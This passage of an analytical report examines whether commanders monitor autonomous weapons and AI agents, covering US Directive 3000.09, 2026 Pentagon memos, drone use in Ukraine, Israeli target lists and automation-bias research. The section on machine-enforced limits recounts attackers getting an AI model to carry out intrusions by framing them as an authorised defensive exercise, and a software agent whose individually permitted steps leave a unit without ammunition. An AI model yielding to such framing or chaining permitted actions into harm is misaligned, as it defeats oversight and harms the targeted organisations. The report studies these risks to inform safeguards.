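Corn usefully compares the landmine with the Phalanx, an automatic system that protects US warships from missiles. Neither can tell a soldier from a civilian, yet many states have banned anti-personnel mines, while the Phalanx has caused no similar alarm. Corn explains that anyone may step on a mine, but very little except an attacking missile flies fast and low towards a warship at sea. The ship's surroundings therefore make up for the system's lack of judgement.

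American experience also suggests that willingness to delegate falls as the search area grows. Deveraux describes an artillery round whose submunitions each scanned a circle roughly 150 metres across for armoured vehicles. The US Army fired it during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and destroyed nearly fifty vehicles. Around the same period, the Pentagon developed and tested a small munition that could search a much wider area, but never fielded it. According to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially with larger search areas or longer missions. High costs also held back such weapons, so the worry about area may not be the only reason they weren't fielded.

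### Weapons control statuses

Air defence crews already work under limits that a commander sets in advance. There are three statuses:

- *Weapons hold*: the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- *Weapons tight*: the crew may fire only at targets that it has positively identified as hostile.
- *Weapons free*: the crew may fire at any target that it has not positively identified as friendly.

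*Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, proposes using the same statuses for autonomous weapons. In a declared conflict in the Taiwan Strait, with little civilian traffic nearby, a commander might set weapons tight or weapons free against warships. In the centre of Tehran the status would be weapons hold, and a person would have to authorise each attack. The commander who chooses the status would be responsible for the consequences, as with a human crew. The proposal has the advantage of using familiar terms, and it replaces a vague question about algorithms with a decision by a named person.

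But the statuses rely on somebody competent identifying the target. A crew under weapons tight uses its own eyes, training and doubts, while a machine uses recognition software, and the commander may not know how often that software goes wrong. The right status also changes with the facts. If ferries start crossing the strait again, someone has to notice and tell the commander, and the weapon has to be able to receive the new order. Finally, a control status covers only when a weapon may fire, so it can't guide an unarmed vehicle choosing a route or software reorganising a supply plan.

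### Certification before use

If nobody will monitor the weapon, the commander needs good reason to expect it to work as intended. The former pilot in Technology and Society proposes "meaningful human certification" at two points. First, a senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Second, the makers and the armed forces prove that the weapon can identify and engage that type of target better than a person could in similar circumstances, and that it can handle unexpected events. A Tomahawk cruise missile aimed at a well-mapped building meets this standard. The former pilot also calls for ending US weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

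But in 2019 engineers did not know how to certify weapons that rely on machine learning. They couldn't predict when image recognition would fail, and it failed on vehicles in unusual positions, such as a bus lying on its side, which are common on a battlefield. The article therefore kept people in charge of finding moving targets. In January 2026 Deveraux still considered US policy ambitious in requiring that the people concerned be able to explain how such a weapon behaves. Explaining a weapon's behavior also matters for Miller's third condition. He says the commander will probably have to severely restrict a weapon's use or give it up if investigators can't find out why it did something unexpected.

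Deveraux would also require operators to earn a formal qualification through classroom study and simulated missions. Commanders would complete a checklist before each use, covering flight paths, the areas where the weapon may attack, and how long it may operate without human contact. This last item is valuable for delegated plans because the commander must decide beforehand how long nobody will be watching, instead of finding out when the link drops.

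### Limits that the machine enforces

A limit is useful only if the machine keeps to it. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, doubts that commanders can rely on a model's own restraint. He cites an intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers got a model to do most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations by presenting the task as an authorised defensive exercise. So Oktenli wants a mechanism outside the model to block any action the commander has not authorised. Deceiving the model would not change the limits this mechanism enforces.

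The system would pause for a fixed time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation did not arrive. Its freedom to act would depend on the stakes. A drone might reposition itself or collect more data without asking, but would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian buildings. Reviewers could later see which actions the mechanism had allowed or blocked.

This is close to the opposite of what the evacuation vehicle did, and on Deveraux's reading US policy on autonomous weapons is similarly strict. A weapon that can't complete its mission within its limits may not carry on under the broader intent. It must get new guidance from a person or, failing that, return to base or destroy itself. This makes sense for a weapon, because holding fire is usually the safer mistake, but not for an ambulance. A vehicle that stopped whenever it lost contact would have left the soldier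 beside the fallen tree. Oktenli's scheme might have allowed the detour as a kind of repositioning, although a detour that delays surgery may do irreversible harm. Whoever sets the default therefore has to consider what happens if the machine stops as well as if it continues.

Oktenli also raises a problem he doesn't fully solve, which is that harm can come from a series of steps that each look permissible. Suppose a software agent with authority over supplies postpones one delivery, reroutes a convoy and releases some trucks for maintenance. Each change is within the agent's permissions, but together they leave a unit without ammunition. Stricter checks for more critical targets will catch a dangerous final step, but here no single step looks dangerous. The two delays in the evacuation story add up in the same way, on a smaller scale.

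### Whether machines can earn a subordinate's freedom

Mission command was designed for people, and critics can fairly ask whether it works when the subordinate is a machine. A lieutenant has trained alongside the commander, shares the danger, and can be punished for cutting corners, while a machine has no career or life to lose. Mark McCallum, writing for The Forge in 2019, notes that Australian doctrine makes mutual trust a prerequisite of mission command. He suspects that people whose lives or legal liability are at stake will prefer "shared consequence" to confidence in code.

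US forces have seen some of this reluctance. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports a small survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of the specialists who direct air strikes for troops on the ground. The specialists saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, even though the drones were remotely piloted, not autonomous. Those with more experience of drones were more willing to use them, which suggests that familiarity reduces reluctance, but doesn't show that the extra confidence was deserved. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its software. The soldiers take this for affection and start to treat the vehicle like a military dog.

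McCallum answers that trust between soldiers depends heavily on institutions. Armed forces recruit to a standard, train people and test them repeatedly. Because they trust these checks, senior leaders accept personal liability for events they never saw. He would build the same kind of checks for autonomous systems, modelled on military aviation, with approved training data, formal qualifications and regular retests. The retests matter because a machine that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when it passed. Hepworth and colleagues give up on mutual trust and settle for one-way confidence, in which people rely on the machine's abilities within set bounds.

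This answers the objection for situations that testers have tried, but it is less convincing for others. When a lieutenant faces something that no exercise covered, conscience and fear of a court martial still influence what he or she does. A machine has only what its designers gave it, and nobody has checked how that works in the new situation. To make up for this, advance limits have to be tighter for machines than for people, so machines must stop or ask more often.

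The other objection comes from mission command doctrine itself. Monitoring progress is one of the four functions of mission command that Hepworth and colleagues list, and the Australian Defence Force warns commanders against "set and forget". An argument based on mission command must therefore account for monitoring, and theirs does. The commander gets periodic updates and an immediate report when the vehicle reaches a reporting trigger, which is also how a busy commander follows human subordinates. But a machine can report only the trouble it detects. If a vehicle mistakes a marked minefield for a meadow, it will send a routine update, and the commander will have no reason to look more closely.

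### Whether anyone would judge by results alone

None of these writers defends outcome acceptance as a principle. Hepworth and colleagues' wording comes closest, but they want every decision to be open to checking. Devitt's system gives the commander a full record. Deveraux suggests that units file a report whenever they use an autonomous weapon, review its effect on the operation in detail, and enter mishaps into a database like the one for aviation safety. The American Mind doesn't call for monitoring during a mission or a review after each one, but it doesn't say that success excuses the method.

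If outcome acceptance exists, it is a habit. The system reports success, the commander has other things to do, and nobody opens the log. Miller's third condition does little to prevent this, because the duty to investigate begins when a weapon does something unexpected and someone finds out. A supply vehicle that cuts through the grounds of a hospital and reaches its destination on time has still met its objective. Unless the commander had marked the hospital as off limits, or somebody there complains, the only evidence is a log that nobody has a reason to read.

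## What armed forces require and what they are known to do

The main American rule requires designers to make intervention possible, but mostly leaves commanders to decide whether anyone will be in a position to intervene. It does not require anyone to follow each mission or review it afterwards, so the log may go unread. It is much harder to find out what commanders do in the field. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists, manufacturers and the parties to a war.

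### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The US issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it the world's first policy on such weapons. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023.

Current U.S. Department of Defense policy requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy's glossary doesn't define that phrase, though it defines minor terms such as "operating state".

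Several provisions concern what happens after launch. Testing must give enough confidence that the weapon will complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, and will otherwise break off or ask an operator for more input. The interface must give operators transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology must be auditable. A drone that hunts enemy radars could meet these requirements with a good console, a working off switch and a complete log, even if nobody watched the console during the mission or read the log afterward.

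Horowitz says the directive's drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". By human judgment he means a person's informed decision before the use of force. He imagines a missile with AI-enabled targeting, fired at enemy aircraft where no radio link works. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds its own target. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but Horowitz thinks people have exercised the necessary judgment.

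He writes in a personal capacity and wants the Pentagon to adopt such weapons faster, but the directive's wording supports him. The directive has a separate category of "operator-supervised" weapons, which operators can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. If appropriate human judgment always required supervision, every autonomous weapon would have to be in this category, and the drafters would have had no reason to define it.

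The Pentagon rewards supervision of some autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if they attack only objects, not people, and defend bases, crewed ships and aircraft, or deployed uncrewed vehicles against urgent or massed attacks. This exemption gives developers a reason to include a supervisor for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but not for a drone that searches for targets far from its base.

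A duty to monitor can also arise indirectly. Under the directive, senior US commanders must use each weapon in line with its design, testing, operator training and approval. If officials approved a weapon on the assumption that an operator would watch it, a commander who uses it without one watching breaks the directive. An outsider would need the approval papers to find out how many weapons were approved on that assumption.

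The directive uses the word "monitoring" for the armed services' duty to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. Engineers could do this thoroughly for a whole fleet without following any of its missions.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't cover the evacuation vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story or the software agent that reroutes convoys in Oktenli's account. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

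### Whether the January 2026 memo dropped the requirement

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent the armed forces a memo setting out a new strategy for artificial intelligence (Department of War, 2026). He doesn't mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgment in it, so he neither repeals nor reaffirms the directive's requirement of appropriate human judgment. Human Rights Watch wrote that the memo "apparently removed" this requirement, but the text doesn't support that.

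Later documents suggest that the directive remained in force. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, described it as American policy, and in June President Donald Trump ordered an update to it.

Human Rights Watch still had grounds for concern. Hegseth told the Pentagon's chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he named testing and certification among the areas where he wants obstacles removed. The directive is department policy, not statute, so the board could arguably waive parts of it. A classified annex may contain more. Officials could use these powers to weaken the requirement without announcing it, but the memo doesn't show that they have.

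The memo matters more for unarmed systems, which the directive never covered. One of the memo's seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth wants monthly reports on how fast the projects deploy their systems. He also wants measures of how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. An officer could do very well on all these measures without knowing how an agent arrived at its plan.

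Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", which leaves the decision about human involvement to the armed forces and the law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March.

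### The rewrite ordered in June

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Trump asked for an update that respects the chain of command and fits the wider policy of adopting AI faster, but he didn't say whether to keep the phrase about human judgment.

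That policy requires national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is designed to be controllable. It defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it as needed. This definition fits delegated plans well. It covers both how a system works and what it achieves, and it applies to unarmed systems, including planning software. But like most of the directive, it describes an ability, and an agency could buy a system with excellent monitoring tools and never assign anyone to use them.

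In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with firmer rules. Autonomous weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, give those operators adequate monitoring data, and include ways to intervene or end an attack. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets. Liang described the bill's path through Congress as uncertain and noted that the House version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon.

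The House draft goes further in scope and would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". Rules that so far cover only weapons would then apply to some software that never fires anything. But the Senate draft, as Liang describes it, would require only that systems *allow* supervision, so a commander could comply without monitoring a mission.

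### The targeting publication of April 2026

In April 2026 the US military revised its joint doctrine on targeting, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon hasn't released the unclassified document, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy in June, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes an expected shift from current practice, in which a human in the loop initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of future war and adversaries' capabilities may require "completely autonomous systems".

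A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Both statements can be true, because the chapter is about the future and the official spoke of the present. The official also didn't define "critical operational decisions." If the term covers only the decision whether to use force, Horowitz's missile has a human in the loop, but if it covers every choice of target, the official promised more than the directive requires. Horowitz says senior leaders sometimes talk about a human in the loop even though none is required.

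The chapter's first phrase is the more revealing one for delegated plans. While a person starts every action, a commander doesn't need to monitor closely, because little happens without an order. Once software starts the actions, monitoring becomes the main task left to people. The doctrine acknowledges some of the risk, warning against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and holding commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. According to Bloomberg's account, it also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. The account doesn't describe any rule on how many systems one person may monitor, or on what that person must be able to see.

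### A new command for autonomous warfare

A new headquarters may help decide these questions. Earlier in 2026, Hegseth told a congressional committee that the military would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. On 30 September he expanded the plan, announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer that would build and provide autonomous systems for the whole military (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up a component command.

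The command doesn't exist yet. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it a concept and says Hegseth's memo of the same day orders officials to prepare a pathway to it by 1 October 2027. Until then, a small Pentagon office will recommend investments, coordinate with the services on staffing and requirements, and try out a faster way of buying equipment. The tasks the guide lists don't include deciding how closely commanders must supervise what the office buys. The Senate committee's draft bill would create a similar command and also make it responsible for doctrine and joint training, where a rule on monitoring would most naturally go.

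### Britain and China

The British government told the UN talks in 2019 that human control comes from "the cumulative effect of multiple safeguards" during development and operation, in a way that suits the context (quoted in Jensen, 2020, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*). The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposed systems that would operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle. This is stricter than the American wording in one respect, because human involvement can't end with the design. But a British commander could still argue that careful testing and a tight search area make up for the lack of a supervisor on a particular mission.

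China supports meaningful human control but defines unacceptable weapons narrowly. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks lists five features of such a weapon, including the absence of human intervention throughout the task and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. A drone with an abort command would lack the latter feature, even if nobody was watching it. The paper is a diplomatic position, not an order to Chinese troops, so it doesn't show what a Chinese officer must do when a drone goes out of contact.

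Australia's command doctrine, with its duty to verify execution, comes closer to requiring monitoring, but its authors had human subordinates in mind.

### Weapons that search without a watcher

Some weapons are designed to work unwatched. The Harpy NG, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It looks for enemy radars and can stay in the air for up to nine hours. In a passage that Jensen quotes, the legal writer Shelby Smith explains that people designate the area and the munition strikes whatever matches its set parameters. She suggests that such limits could provide "an element of control without the need for human monitoring".

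Before launch, the crew knows where the Harpy will search and what type of signal it will attack. During the flight, nobody needs to see which radar it has found or what is next to it. Afterwards, the crew might learn that a radar has stopped transmitting, but this doesn't prove the Harpy hit it, because an operator who fears an attack can also switch a radar off. Smith describes how the weapon works in general, and neither she nor Jensen follows a particular mission. The Harpy therefore shows that an armed force can buy a weapon for unmonitored use, but not how often commanders use it that way or what they check afterwards.

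Air defence guns work differently because the crew stays with them. The Phalanx on US warships normally fires under direct human control. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to automatic mode. Horowitz reports that the US Navy has used the Phalanx in the last two years to protect ships from Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. The operator can see the tactical picture before switching modes and stays at the console afterwards. The same is true of the crews of Patriot and Aegis, two larger air defence systems with automatic modes. Their presence does not show how much they can usefully do in the seconds available.

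### Ukrainian drones that lose their link

Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. This figure does not measure the use of autonomy, because people steer many of these drones by video all the way to the target.

Jamming pushes units to give the drones more independence. It is often worst near the target, so the pilot may lose the picture in the last few hundred metres. One solution is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and the software steers towards it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation can raise the share of successful attacks from 10-20% to 70-80%.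 With gains like that, few units would call a drone back just because nobody could watch its last seconds of flight.

A pilot who uses terminal guidance has seen and chosen the target but may not see the impact. Once the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack if soldiers climb out of a targeted vehicle to surrender or a civilian car pulls up beside it. But the period without supervision is short.

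The ten drones reportedly searched for their own targets after losing contact with their operators. According to the developer, people knew only the area and the kinds of target that the software could recognise, and no operator had selected the object that a drone finally attacked. US definitions use that selection to distinguish semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons, so the same drone may be either, depending on whether jamming starts before or after an operator selects the target.

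In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on software by the Ukrainian company Swarmer that lets a group of drones coordinate an attack. In one night attack, three drones flew to a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strike. A unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. People chose the target area and kept the decision to attack, while the drones set the timing and order. This is a small delegated plan, because the crew knows what the swarm is supposed to hit but doesn't direct each drone. The Journal's account relied on the company and on soldiers who use its product, and both have reason to stress that people remain in charge.

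We know more about what Ukrainian forces check afterwards, because the government rewards results. Under a scheme it expanded in 2025, drone units upload video of their hits, officials verify the footage, and the units earn points that they can exchange for more drones and other equipment. The officials need to know whether the drone hit a real Russian target and how much damage it did, but not how the software chose between two vehicles or what a drone that missed flew into. Units also have little reason to upload footage that earns no points. No known practice comes much closer to systematic outcome acceptance, though units may review their failures privately.

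When an attacker publishes nothing, investigators have to rely on what the strike leaves behind. After the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators couldn't determine from the wreckage what limits the Russian crew had set, or whether anyone in the unit later found out, or cared, that civilians had died.

### Israeli target lists

The best-known account of Israel's use of AI in Gaza is *Lavender*, which the journalist Yuval Abraham published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* in April 2024. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system of the same name that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said that at one stage it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, and they put its error rate at about 10%. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack,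 mainly to check that the person was a man. Commentators often cite Israel's use of AI in Gaza as proof that soldiers no longer supervise machines, but *Lavender* is about the narrower matter of how targets were chosen and approved.

The 20 seconds were spent approving a target. Human crews carried out the bombing, and Lavender didn't fly an aircraft or choose a route. If the account is right, a person approved every target but contributed very little, so required human approval can become a formality. The account isn't direct evidence of whether people monitor autonomous systems while they operate.

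Two other parts of Abraham's report do concern how attacks were carried out. Officers said that a second system alerted them when a suspect entered his home, and that hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. Sometimes the man had left since the attack was approved, but nobody checked again just before it, and the bomb killed his family. The officers also said that the army had stopped assessing the damage after strikes on low-ranking suspects, to save time, and that they often didn't know whom they had killed. On this account, the army skipped both checks while using crewed aircraft, so commanders can fail to monitor an attack even when the aircraft isn't autonomous.

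The Israeli army disputes this. It told *+972* and *The Guardian* that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and the army hasn't published the records that could show how long the reviews took. The six officers agree with each other on many details, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible, but they can't establish how the whole army worked over many months.

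### The war with Iran and the school in Minab

During the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, a strike hit an elementary school next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in the city of Minab. Bloomberg reports an estimate of 120 children killed. Common Dreams reports 155 children and staff killed and says that an American cruise missile hit the school. The Pentagon announced an investigation.

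According to Bloomberg, the US military used Anthropic's AI tools, which run on the Pentagon's classified networks, in its operations in Iran. But neither Bloomberg nor Common Dreams reports a finding that software chose the school, recommended it or failed to flag it, so AI's part in the strike remains an open question. Common Dreams mentions the strike in a passage about faster, AI-assisted targeting, and readers can easily take it as an example of such targeting.

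The use of a cruise missile suggests the mistake happened before launch. Cruise missiles normally fly to a fixed destination, so the strike probably didn't involve a delegated plan. If planners sent the missile to the wrong building, or to the right coordinates for a base whose buildings had changed use, the case resembles the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Checking the school again shortly before impact might have helped, but only if the crew could still divert the missile.

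Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent such errors. Software could compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and alert a person to anything odd. But witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Both groups are discussing the quality of approval. The public record on Iran contains almost nothing about whether anyone monitored an autonomous system as it carried out a plan, or whether the US military gave such a system a plan to carry out.

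### What officers and cadets think of delegation

Surveys can show whether soldiers would want to delegate, but not what they do. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). The trainees were much less willing to deploy alongside robots that could use lethal force by themselves than alongside robots under human control. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who surveyed students at American war colleges, likewise found that human supervision made officers more willing to trust AI-enabled machines. These results fit the older survey by Macdonald and Schneider, in which the specialists who direct air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones.

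So officers seem to like the idea of supervision, but that doesn't mean they would supervise in practice. A cadet answering a questionnaire has no second mission to run and no jammed link, and loses nothing by choosing the cautious answer. Someone who commands forty drones with a staff of three may hold the same opinion but watch only the two that matter most. The survey questions are also mostly about weapons. An officer who would never let a drone choose its own target may happily leave a supply route to software, and unmonitored delegation could become routine in logistics first.

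A better survey would ask officers who have used such systems how often they looked at the feed during their last ten missions and how often they opened the log afterwards. People misremember and have reasons to flatter themselves, but the answers would at least describe what officers did.

### The records that would settle the question

There is little evidence of what commanders do in practice. For the Harpy, we have only a description of the weapon. For the Ukrainian drones, we have statements from developers and soldiers, and for Gaza, we have the accounts of six anonymous officers and an official denial. None of this supports a general claim that commanders do or don't monitor autonomous systems.

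The armed forces could provide a good deal of the answer from their own files. For a given mission, an investigator would want:

- the approval papers for the system, which would show whether officials assumed that someone would supervise it;
- the order, with its limits and its instructions for a lost link;
- the console and radio logs, which would show who was on duty, what they could see and when contact failed;
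- the system's own record of what it detected and why it changed its plan;
- any later review, with a note of who read the record and what they did about it.

For the radar-hunting drone, the console log might show that one operator was responsible for six drones and never opened the feed of the one that hit a fishing boat. The order might show that the commander had accepted this because no fishing boats were supposed to be there. Outsiders without both documents could easily blame the wrong person.

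Governments release very little of this information. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who declined to comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies Directive 3000.09. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew when a drone stops responding to its operator's commands would know when to jam it. But the Pentagon could publish overall figures, such as the share of missions in which operators lost contact or the share of logs that somebody reviewed, without revealing how any one weapon works.

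The Senate committee's draft bill would partly help. Besides the records on target selection, it would set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. However, the repository would contain only missions in which someone noticed a problem. To find out whether commanders accept results without checking them, an inspector would have to draw a random sample of missions reported as successful and count how many of their logs anyone had opened.

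## Whether people can monitor autonomous systems effectively

Records that somebody watched every mission wouldn't show whether the watching did any good. The case for supervision assumes that a person monitoring a system will notice when it goes wrong, work out why and stop it in time. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption since the Second World War, first on radar operators and later on pilots and industrial plant operators. They have found that capable, willing supervisors fail in predictable ways.

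### Why supervisors miss things

Attention falls during long watches when little happens. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force found that its radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half hour than during it. A person monitoring an uncrewed vessel across an ocean has a similar job, but the watch lasts for weeks and the event they are watching for may never happen.

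People also lose track of a task when a machine does it for them, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system to help with it, then made the system fail. People who had left the decisions to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. These effects were smaller for people who had kept a share of the decisions. The commander in the evacuation story faces this problem when the vehicle's message about the fallen tree arrives. A commander who has been busy with other work must figure out where the vehicle is, why it is late and what lies on either side of the track before judging the detour.

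Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and to miss or discount evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Errors of omission are the greater danger with a delegated plan, because a vehicle that mistakes a minefield for a meadow gives no warning.

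People can become worse at monitoring a system as it becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The more reliable system can still be the safer choice. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake in 10 of every 1,000 missions and its wary supervisor catches half of them, so five get through. Another makes one such mistake in 1,000 missions and its complacent supervisor almost never catches it, so about one gets through. The second system is safer, but nearly all of the safety comes from the machine, and a commander who also counts on the supervisor will overestimate the protection.

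### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A person decided to fire at the Tornado. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they took to be self-defence. The battery was still waiting for its own communications equipment, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had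 given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In the F/A-18 case, by contrast, the crew had been keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado shootdown, the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre writes in his book *Army of None* (2018). When the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, they received an order to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

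John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, put much of the blame on how the Army had prepared its crews. It had turned them into monitors of a largely automatic system and drilled them in procedures, but hadn't taught them to judge when the system was wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) draw on both Hawley and the British inquiry in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, and add that the organisation's normal practice favoured the automatic settings.

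The air defence crew in the Tornado case had a minute, which is a long time in air defence, but still missed the software's error. They were checking its classification on a screen that displayed the same classification. To catch the error, they needed another source of information, such as a link to a unit that knew where the British aircraft were. With only that screen, even ten minutes might not have helped, unless the aircraft had turned in that time.

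The usual counterexample is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation found more narrowly that Aegis had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's large displays didn't show altitude, so operators had to look it up on a smaller screen. In both accounts, Aegis had better information than the crew, who acted on their fears instead.

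People make such mistakes without any automation to mislead them. In April 1994 two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board, because the pilots took them for Iraqi Hinds. Technology and Society recounts that one person aboard the radar aircraft overseeing the area had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters didn't know. That information would have stopped the attack if it had reached the controller.

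Opponents of autonomy often cite the Patriot case, and its defenders often cite the Vincennes. We can't estimate how often supervisors fail from either case, because nobody holds an inquiry when an operator quietly prevents a disaster. The Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification and the Vincennes crew overlooked correct data, so telling operators to trust the machine more, or less, would have helped one crew and harmed the other.

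### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn studied how people respond to a machine's advice in a military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback after each. They then judged ten more pictures in which part of the aircraft was hidden, with either ten or seven seconds for each.

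After most answers, a supposed team member gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In some rounds the participant received no advice, and the first answer was final.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time on the AI's advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25% of the time on the AI's advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

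A person who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the advice well, so switching alone doesn't show automation bias. The fall to 16% could reflect better judgement or stubbornness. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence for better judgement. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, the rate of accurate switching was higher for those who knew more about AI, rising from around 50% to nearly 70%.

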